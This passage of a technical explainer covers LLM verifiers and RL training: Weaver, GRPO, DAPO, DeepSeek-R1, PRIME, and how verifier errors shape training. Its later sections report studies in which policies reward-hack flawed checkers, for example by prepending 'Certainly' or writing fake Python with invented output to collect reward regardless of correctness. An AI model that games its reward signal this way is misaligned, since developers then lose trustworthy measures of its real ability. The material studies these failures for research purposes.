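
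These results apply to verifiers that write out their checks. A reward model that only outputs a score processes each solution in a single pass and uses far less compute, so it reaches the break-even point much earlier.

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a policy to imitate expert solutions falls behind a simple method that learns from a verifier's rewards, by a margin that grows with the square root of the test-time compute. This does not contradict the points above, because "without verification" in the title refers to this kind of imitation training.

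### Combining weak verifiers

A system can also use its verification compute to run many different verifiers instead of running one many times. Averaging their scores weights poor verifiers as heavily as good ones. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, describe Weaver, which weights verifiers by their estimated reliability. It converts each verifier's score to a yes or no, discards verifiers that seem too unreliable, and returns the solution most likely to be correct given the remaining votes.

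Estimating reliability normally requires many solutions with known labels. Weaver uses the agreement between verifiers instead. If verifiers i and j make independent errors and a share p of solutions is correct, then

P(both accept) = p T_i T_j + (1 − p) F_i F_j,

where T and F are again the true and false positive rates. Anyone can measure the left side without knowing which solutions are correct. With 33 verifiers there are 528 such pairs and only 66 unknown rates, so a program can search for the rates that fit best. A small labelled sample, 1% of the test questions, supplies p.

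The weights can overturn a majority vote. Suppose half of the solutions are correct. One verifier, which accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones, accepts a solution. Three others, which each accept 60% of correct solutions and 40% of incorrect ones, reject it. The acceptance multiplies the odds that the solution is correct by 9, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. The final odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour, which is a 73% probability that the solution is correct.

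The team had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 solutions to each question and applied 33 open reward models and prompted judges. The average covers MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of MMLU questions on academic subjects:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 72.7% |
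| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Oracle | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver also scored slightly higher than a single attempt by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, which averaged 86.7%. On MATH-500, choosing solutions by the plain average of scores from ten highly ranked reward models was less accurate than taking the first solution.

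The gain may be smaller than it appears. Verifiers do not make independent errors, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking benefit of each added verifier to shared biases on hard examples. They also tried fitting separate weights for easy and hard questions, which they sorted by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect solutions. That ratio is unknown for a new question, so any gain from this step may not carry over to real use.

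Running all the verifiers brings the total computation to about 35 exaFLOPs (35 × 10^18 operations) per question. To reduce this, the team trained a verifier with 400 million parameters to imitate Weaver's combined score, using 80% of the questions for training and the rest for testing. It kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and cut the total to about 1 exaFLOP, nearly all of which seems to go to generating the 100 solutions. Such a small verifier is specific to its task, so it suits developers who have many similar questions.

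### Where selection still helps

Selection can only recover solutions the policy sometimes produces, and it adds less as the policy improves. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's survey caught 68% of weak solvers' wrong solutions but only 17% of strong solvers'. If it accepted 95% of correct solutions in both cases, resampling until it accepted one would raise a policy's accuracy from 20% to 43% in the weak case, but only from 80% to 82% in the strong case. Current models are in the strong case on most of the benchmarks in this section.

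Selecting among samples with a verifier remains useful in three situations. In formal proof, the gains from drawing more samples have practically no ceiling, so even a policy that rarely succeeds is useful. Selection also helps on hard mathematics problems with a short answer, if the right answer appears among the samples but is not the most common one. Finally, it can help on problems well above the level on which the verifier was trained, as with the near doubling on AIME 2024.

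The third is long tasks whose output, such as a software patch, can't be chosen by majority vote. Selection helps a little on these tasks even when strong models write the candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* reports that verifiers for such tasks get better with a finer scoring scale, repeated evaluation and separate judgements on several criteria. A finer scale helps because good candidates often tie on a coarse one, which leaves the choice between them to chance. Checking also adds proportionally less to the total work here, since an agent may have run hundreds of commands to produce each candidate.

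## Training the policy on verifier rewards

Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, but developers can also use a verifier's scores to train it.

### Fine-tuning on accepted solutions

The simplest method is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is a single round of the expert iteration used with proof checkers. Developers sample solutions from the policy and train it to imitate the ones the verifier accepts. The method needs only ordinary fine-tuning and a yes-or-no verdict, but its training data favours easy problems. With ten samples per problem, a problem the policy solves 90% of the time supplies about nine examples, and one it solves 10% of the time supplies about one. Developers can reduce this imbalance by capping the number of examples per problem, but the method still ignores the rejected solutions, which could be used to train the policy to avoid mistakes.

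Results also depend on which version of the policy generates the samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, compared two ways of sampling solutions to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters. One took all the solutions from the starting model, and the other sampled new ones from the current policy during training. They performed about equally at first, but sampling from the current policy was clearly better later, when it had moved away from the starting model.

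### Policy gradients

Reinforcement learning can also learn from rejected solutions. For a problem x and a sampled solution with tokens y₁, y₂, and so on, a policy-gradient method moves the weights in the direction

A × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the policy gives to each token, and ∇ log π is the direction of weight change that raises that probability fastest. A is the advantage, the reward minus a baseline. A positive advantage makes the solution more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

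If the reward is 1 or 0 and the baseline is zero, rejected solutions contribute nothing to the update, which is then the same as fine-tuning on newly sampled accepted solutions. A better baseline is the average reward the policy gets on the problem. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, a success has an advantage of 0.1 and a failure has an advantage of −0.9. If it succeeds 10% of the time, a success has an advantage of 0.9. This baseline makes individual updates less noisy, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled solution.

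Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017, gets its baseline from a value model, which predicts the future reward after every token. The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of the solution.

### GRPO, step by step

GRPO replaces the value model with a comparison between rollouts. The policy writes G solutions to the same problem, the verifier gives them rewards r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of rollout i is

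Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

With outcome rewards, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose the verifier accepts two of eight rollouts. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433, which gives:

| Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 accepted | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 rejected | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

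The positive and negative advantages always sum to zero, and here each side totals 3.46 in magnitude. If the verifier accepts seven of the eight rollouts, each accepted rollout gets +0.38 and the rejected one gets −2.65. A rare verdict therefore has a large effect, even if it is mistaken.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant, so rewards of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as 1 and 0. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the three algorithms through the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and DAPO discards groups in which it is zero. Without the division, the accepted rollouts in the example would get +0.75 and the rejected ones −0.25. The division also gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy problems. A group with one success in eight has 66% as much total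 positive advantage as an evenly split group under GRPO, but only 44% without the division.

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the policy gradually moves away from the version that wrote them. To limit this, it compares the two versions token by token. Let ρ be the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that wrote the rollout. For each token, GRPO maximises

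min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

and averages the result over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and A is +1.73, the first term rises until ρ reaches 1.2 and then stays at 2.08, so there is nothing to gain from making the token still more likely. For a rejected rollout, the term stops rewarding further change when ρ falls below 0.8. If a token has moved in the wrong direction, taking the minimum keeps the full correction in place.

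D is the penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model, usually the starting model. It estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

D is zero if both models give the token the same probability. It is 0.19 if the policy's probability is twice the reference model's, and 0.31 if it is half. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

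In the first large test of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 questions, with 64 rollouts per question. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The rewards came from a trained reward model rather than a rule. In a smaller experiment, GRPO also beat fine-tuning on freshly sampled accepted solutions. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to GRPO's graded rewards and penalties. Because the fine-tuning used only right-or-wrong verdicts, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of penalizing wrong solutions from the effect of grading.

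### Groups without a signal

If the verifier accepts all the rollouts in a group, or none of them, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The group then contributes nothing to the policy gradient. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G:

| Chance of solving the problem | Identical rewards, 8 rollouts | Identical rewards, 16 rollouts |
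|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Below 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% |

Developers therefore often select problems of medium difficulty. Manning's *Reasoning & Inference-Time Scaling*, a textbook chapter overview, gives 20% to 80% as a common range for the model's solve rate. But a problem that is suitable at the start of training may become too easy later.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, filters during training instead. Its dynamic sampling draws problems, generates 16 rollouts for each and discards any group that is entirely right or entirely wrong, until the batch contains 512 mixed groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) points out that generating the discarded rollouts takes extra computation. The DAPO team had argued that a few very long responses often determine how long generation takes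 anyway, and reported that their run reached the same accuracy sooner with filtering.

Filtering provides no training signal on problems the policy never solves. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on dynamic sampling by amplifying the advantages on difficult problems, but this also requires at least one success in the group.

DAPO includes several other changes to GRPO. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B and added the changes one by one, measuring average accuracy over 32 runs on AIME 2024:

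| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + Ignore rollouts cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + Penalise excessive length gradually | 41% |
| + Weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| + Dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, though the gain from each change might differ if they were added in another order. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model, using twice as many training steps.

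The first and third changes concern responses that reach the length limit. Scoring these as failures can penalise sound reasoning for its length. The final system subtracts nothing up to 16,384 tokens, then a penalty that grows to 1 at 20,480 tokens. The clipping change is meant to preserve variety. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 1% stops being reinforced at 1.2%, while one at 90% has no effective limit. DAPO raises the limit to 1.28, so the rare token is still reinforced only up to 1.28% before the next batch. The equal weighting corrects for GRPO's averaging within each rollout, which makes a token in a 10,000-token response count a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token response.

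The team also changed the training problems to suit the verifier. All 17,000 have whole-number answers, which a rule can compare reliably. If an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a + b + c.

### Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1

The name RLVR comes from *Tülu 3* (2024), by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on example responses, then on GPT-4o's judgments of which responses were better, and used RLVR as the last stage. The roughly 30,000 prompts for this stage came from GSM8K, MATH and a set of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The team used PPO with a fixed reward for a correct response and zero otherwise. RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. These gains are modest, but the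 model had already been through two stages of training.

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in *Nature* in September 2025, applied reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. For the first model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped the imitation stage and ran GRPO on DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model. A rule-based reward checked mathematical answers against a reference and programs against test suites. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning between designated tags.

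Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 updates. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 samples. Responses became much longer and more often included checks and alternative approaches, although training did not directly reward either change. Researchers disagree about how far such training creates new abilities rather than bringing out existing ones.

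Rules and tests scored the DeepSeek model's attempts, and GRPO used the group of attempts only to estimate what score to expect. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* is slightly misleading when it describes GRPO as a technique by which the model scored its own attempts using estimates.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained the final R1 model in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it used rejection sampling and fine-tuned the model again, on both reasoning and other tasks. Finally, a second round of reinforcement learning combined rule-based rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

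| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After first examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 57.5% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.2% | 39.6% | 49.2% |

The extra stages helped much more in programming than in competition mathematics, where R1-Zero was already nearly as good as the final model.

DeepSeek gives two reasons for not using trained reward models on reasoning tasks. The team observed policies exploiting these models in large-scale training, and retraining the models in response takes more computation and complicates the process. The first version of its paper, from January 2025, also listed process reward models among the team's unsuccessful attempts. The team wrote that it is hard to divide general reasoning into steps and to judge whether a step is correct, and that a learned step scorer makes reward hacking more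 likely.

These arguments for rules apply only where a reliable rule exists. For prose proofs, DeepSeek later trained DeepSeekMath-V2 on grades from a learned verifier, which it kept retraining. DeepSeek divided tasks in a similar way for DeepSeek-V3.2, according to its December 2025 report. Reasoning and agent tasks get rule-based outcome rewards, a length penalty and a language reward, while general tasks get scores from a generative reward model with separate criteria for each prompt.

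Developers have also relaxed the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its weight was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* but 0.001 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the current policy every 400 steps. *DAPO* drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to change a great deal. The penalty guards against exploiting a flawed reward, so dropping it is safer when the verifier is reliable. Practice still varied in 2026. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO*, on mathematical reasoning with tools, uses a rule-based verifier without the penalty, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* includes the penalty in its version of GRPO.

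### Rewards from running programs

CodeRL, published by Salesforce researchers in 2022, was an early system that trained a code-writing model on test results. A program earned a reward of −1 if it failed to compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and 1 if it passed them all. A second model learned to predict the result from the program text, and its estimates helped assign credit to individual tokens. The code-writing model had only 770 million parameters and, with one attempt per problem, solved less than 3% of APPS, a programming benchmark.

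A policy can learn to fix its code after seeing test results, as programmers do. In *RLEF* (2024), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues at Meta gave Llama 3.1 models up to three attempts at competition problems. After a failed attempt, the model saw the results of the public tests and could revise its program. To earn the reward, the final program also had to pass hidden tests, so special-casing the public tests did not help. The success rate on the CodeContests benchmark rose from 27.5% to 40.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 10.5% to 16.0% for the 8-billion one. The trained models repaired fewer programs when the test results were replaced with feedback from an unrelated problem, so they had learned to use the feedback rather than merely try again.

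Running tests is much slower for large software projects. DeepSeek said it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluation took so long. Meta's SWE-RL (2025) computes its reward without running code. It scores how closely the text of the policy's patch matches the accepted one, from 0 to 1, and gives −1 if the response has the wrong format. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the resulting 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified. The model achieved this as part of a system that also generates many candidate patches and uses tests to choose one.

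A narrower test gave the models the files to edit and one attempt at each patch. The original Llama model solved 5.4%, largely because it rarely used the required edit format. Imitation training raised this to 29.6%, compared with 34.8% for reinforcement learning with SWE-RL. When training rewarded only exact matches with the accepted patch, the model solved 29.0%.

Textual similarity is a crude measure of correctness. If the right fix changes "<" to "<=" in a 100-character patch, a patch that leaves out the "=" still scores above 0.99, while an equally good fix written differently may score much lower. The reward trains the policy to write plausible patches, but the policy can't learn from it whether a patch works.

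Open projects have since trained software agents on real test results. DeepSWE, released by Agentica and Together AI in July 2025, trained Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 tasks from R2E-Gym. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed the tests and 0 otherwise. If a trajectory ran out of time, steps or context, the team excluded it from the update, much as DAPO ignores truncated responses. After about 200 training steps, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 23% to 42%.

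A team at Nebius, a cloud computing company, compared rejection sampling with reinforcement learning on the same task. Its starting model, Qwen2.5-72B, solved about 11% of SWE-bench Verified. Rejection sampling, which fine-tuned the model on its own successful trajectories, raised this to 20%, and reinforcement learning with a modified DAPO then raised it to 39%. Gains are much smaller when the policy is already good at the task, as in the Dockerless experiment, where training with real tests added less than two points.

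Agents also make the weakness of a single final reward more obvious. An agent may run a hundred commands before it submits a patch. With plain GRPO, every command in a successful trajectory gets the same positive advantage, including those that wasted time.

### Rewarding individual steps

A process reward model can assign different rewards within one solution. *DeepSeekMath* describes a step-level version of GRPO in which the reward model scores every step and the algorithm normalises the scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. In the paper's small experiment, this version did better than rewarding only the outcome.

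When step scores are added up, one wrongly high score raises the credit of every step before it. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Their sum is 2.0, and inserting a pointless step that also scores 0.9 raises it to 2.9. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PURE, a method that uses the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the worst one gets 0.2 and later steps get nothing, so inserting the pointless step no longer helps.

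Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, address a different problem, which is that a reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. Retraining an ordinary process reward model requires new step labels. Their method, PRIME, needs only outcome labels. It uses two copies of the starting model, one that it trains as the reward model and one that stays frozen as the reference. The reward for a token is

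r(yₜ) = β log(π_reward(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ))

where each π is the probability that the model gives to the token after the preceding text, and β is now 0.05. A token to which the reward model gives twice the reference's probability earns 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035.

The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution, which a sigmoid function converts into a predicted probability that the solution is correct. For example, if the reward model assigns the whole text e²⁰ times the probability that the reference model does, the score is 1 and the predicted probability is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions match the outcome verifier's results. Because the score is a sum over tokens, this training also produces a reward for each token. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced the method and found that adding step labels to the training data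 brought no further improvement.

Each round of PRIME works as follows:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
2. The outcome verifier scores them. In mathematics the score is 1 or 0, and in programming it is the share of tests passed.
3. The program drops problems that are too easy or too hard.
4. The reward model trains on the remaining solutions and their outcome scores, then scores every token.
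5. The policy trains on an advantage that combines the token rewards with the outcome reward.

The baseline for the outcome part is the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem. In the earlier example, where two of eight solutions succeeded, an accepted solution would get 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and a rejected one 0 − 2/7 = −0.29.

Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with PRIME and with outcome rewards alone. They evaluated both after 240 steps:

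| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome rewards alone | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| MATH-500 | 66.2% | 73.2% | 78.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8% | 35.4% | 40.3% |
| LeetCode | 21.7% | 28.3% | 31.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 28.8% | 36.9% | 41.0% |

PRIME beat outcome rewards alone by 4.1 points on average. Outcome rewards alone produced about two thirds of PRIME's total gain over the starting model. The lead was 3.7% in a run of 800 steps and 4.4% with 16 solutions per problem, so it does not seem to disappear with more training. The paper's headline improvement of 15.1 points is PRIME's gain over the starting model after 592 steps, and outcome rewards alone would probably have produced most of it.

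PRIME took 40% as many steps as the outcome-only run to reach the same training reward. Each step took 28% longer by the paper's timings (24% according to its text), so the total time was about half that of the outcome-only run.

Cui and colleagues found that updating the reward model along with the policy was essential. When they trained a reward model beforehand on 500,000 additional solutions and then kept it fixed, it started out accurate but became less so as the policy trained. Updating it helped, but starting from a plain copy of the policy worked better, which they suggest is because the copy is better matched to the policy's solutions. The loss of accuracy in fixed models may also explain why Liu and colleagues found that process reward models generally do no better than outcome models in reinforcement learning, since most process reward models are kept fixed.

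However, the team measured the reward model's accuracy by whether it scored right solutions above wrong ones, which doesn't show that its token rewards identify faulty reasoning. If a solution reaches the right answer by an invalid step, the outcome verifier marks it correct, and the reward model learns from that label.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents by rewarding whole actions instead of tokens. It trains the reward model on pairs of trajectories for the same task, which requires knowing only which one did better. This suits tasks where no checker can classify an attempt as simply right or wrong.

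## What verifier errors do to training

When a system uses a verifier only to choose an answer, a false positive spoils that one answer. In training, it changes the policy's weights. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to a problem, of which two are correct, and the verifier accepts those two and one of the wrong ones. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so GRPO gives these advantages:

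| Rollouts | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +1.29 | +1.73 |
| 1 wrong but accepted | 1 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| 5 wrong and rejected | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The update reinforces the wrong solution as strongly as each of the correct ones, and reinforces the correct ones less than it should. A false negative also distorts the update. If the verifier's only mistake had been to reject one of the two correct solutions, that solution would have got −0.38, like the six wrong ones, and the other correct solution would have got +2.65.

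A single update changes little, but over thousands of updates, the damage from verifier errors depends mostly on whether the verifier repeats the same mistake and whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the solution is correct. A verifier with random errors accepts correct solutions at a rate T and wrong ones at a rate F, whatever the solutions look like, and its Youden's index J is T − F. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what GRPO does with such a verifier. The simplest version of their argument considers a single problem and follows p, the probability that the policy's solution is wrong:

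1. The average reward is q = T(1 − p) + Fp = T − Jp. Since rewards are 1 or 0, their standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)).
2. A correct solution has an average advantage of (T − q)/σ and a wrong one (F − q)/σ. The difference between them is J/σ.
3. The policy has an adjustable parameter z that determines p through p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Averaged over the rollouts, a policy-gradient update changes z by −η p(1 − p) J/σ, where η is the learning rate.
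4. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much.

Together these steps give

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where t is training time. Apart from J, every quantity on the right is positive or zero, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, p shrinks towards 0 and the policy learns to solve the problem. If J is zero, p stays the same on average. If J is below zero, p grows towards 1 and the policy unlearns whatever it could do.

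As long as J is positive, verifier errors change only the speed of learning. For a problem that the policy solves half the time, J/σ is 2 with a perfect verifier and 1.6 with one that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so learning is 80% as fast. With a J of 0.5, training needs about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues conclude that noise affects how fast the policy learns but not the eventual result, and that a developer can make up for a mediocre verifier with more computation.

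This conclusion rests on several assumptions:

- Errors are random. The verifier must not favour one kind of wrong solution over another.
- The policy learns each problem separately, so nothing it learns on one problem affects another.
- Updates are small, and groups are large enough for averages to describe them. Real groups of eight or sixteen add random fluctuations.
- The policy solves the problem at least occasionally. At p = 1 the equation gives no change at all.
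- Training has no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty, p settles at a point between 0 and its starting value, and a lower J moves that point closer to the start. Random errors then do lower the final accuracy.

The first assumption matters most, because real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly.

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the verdicts of the test suites as true and flipped some of them at random. The policy could initially solve about 12.8% of 594 validation problems. After two passes through the data, the averages over five runs were:

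| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction every time. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would catch up.

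At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their result for the final phase of learning, but that result implies the opposite, because it predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives. The division by σ is a better explanation. On a hard problem most solutions are wrong, so a verifier that accepts many wrong solutions produces widely varying rewards, and dividing by a large σ shrinks the useful difference. For a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the equation predicts learning 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. On easy problems, it predicts faster learning with the false positives.

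The collapse at −0.1 fits the equation less well. The predicted drift is only about a fifteenth as fast as learning with perfect verdicts, yet the policy collapsed almost completely in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that some responses grew long enough to hit the length limit. The training software scores those as failures, which would have lowered J further.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

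A systematic error depends on some property of the solution, such as its format or a particular word. The policy can learn to produce or avoid that property, so the verifier's error rates change during training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such errors in an otherwise perfect checker. The policy had to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute every answer to such problems, so the team could follow the policy's true accuracy throughout. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, using new problems at every step. These are the shares of 500 test problems that the models solved with one attempt:

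| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

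Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy learned to avoid them. When the checker rejected answers with the LaTeX marker, the policy stopped using the marker, and the verdicts were correct from then on. Another checker rejected every response in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models then learned arithmetic, but later than usual. False negatives are harder to escape if they cover every answer to a group of problems, since the policy then gets no useful signal on those problems.

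Systematic false positives were much worse. With the 10% tolerance, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all rollouts then earned the same reward, so the policy had little left to learn from and its accuracy levelled off. The word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because the policy learned to put it at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution, which guaranteed the reward whether or not the arithmetic was right. Qwen became less reliable, but it could still solve 90.0% of the problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 91.0% after training with the perfect checker.

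Rewarding the word "python" led to a collapse. The policy could not run code, so it learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output. The reward therefore also encouraged a bad method of doing arithmetic. Even with 16 attempts, Qwen solved only 4.0% of the problems.

### Why the initial error rate does not predict the outcome

To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. For each phrase they measured how often the untrained model used it and how good the solutions containing it were. The second measure, the conditional advantage, is the average advantage those solutions would get from a perfect checker. It is positive if solutions with the phrase are better than the others. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

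| Trigger phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "Reason step by" comes from the instructions, which the policy ended up repeating instead of solving the problem. Before training, this phrase was about as common as "to the result", but "to the result" can appear in a correct calculation, as in "add 5 to the result". "Let me verify" came with equally poor solutions but was rarer, and the policy stopped using it as it learned to calculate.

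A checker that accepts fewer wrong answers can do more damage. When the tolerance was cut in half, so that the checker accepted wrong answers only if they were too high or only if they were too low, the initial false positive rate fell but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because errors on both sides keep the policy aimed at the right answer, while errors on one side push it to overshoot or undershoot.

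The equation from Rad and colleagues cannot produce these collapses. A checker that accepts every correct answer has a T of 1, so J is 1 − F, which is never negative. The equation treats all wrong solutions alike and each problem separately, but the policy can use one trick on every problem, while it must work out each correct answer individually.

A trigger also has to work reliably. When the checker accepted responses containing "python" only half the time, the policy did not exploit the trigger and learned almost normally. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely.

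Occasional use of a perfect checker also helps. Using one every tenth step undid most of the harm in the cases that had levelled off, but the "python" case needed one every second step to avoid collapse. In most of these runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model showed the same patterns. A model already trained to follow instructions gave partly different results. It never wrote "python", so it never triggered that error, but it collapsed under most of the tolerances that had only held back the other models. All the experiments use a single arithmetic task and planted errors, so they show what systematic errors can do to training, but not how often real verifiers have these effects.

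### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Two papers from 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. The more optimistic is Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP, with 16 rollouts per task. In the main experiment, each group of rollouts had a fixed chance of having all its test results flipped, so that every pass became a fail and every fail a pass. The chance applied afresh each time a task came up. The score is the average share of tests passed on 90 validation tasks, taken at two fixed points late in training:

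| Groups flipped | Score | Difference from no flips, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |

At 50% noise, the score fell to 0.355, and runs differed greatly. The losses at noise levels up to 20% are small, but the intervals include a loss of about three points, and they cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 tasks. Plesner and colleagues write that the results do not establish a general threshold of tolerable noise.

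Flipping a whole group is also an unusually mild error. It turns every reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average update still points in the right direction, with 60% of its normal strength. When all 16 solutions in a group are correct, flipping the whole group has no effect because the rewards are still equal. Flipping the verdict on only one of them gives that correct solution an advantage of −3.87.

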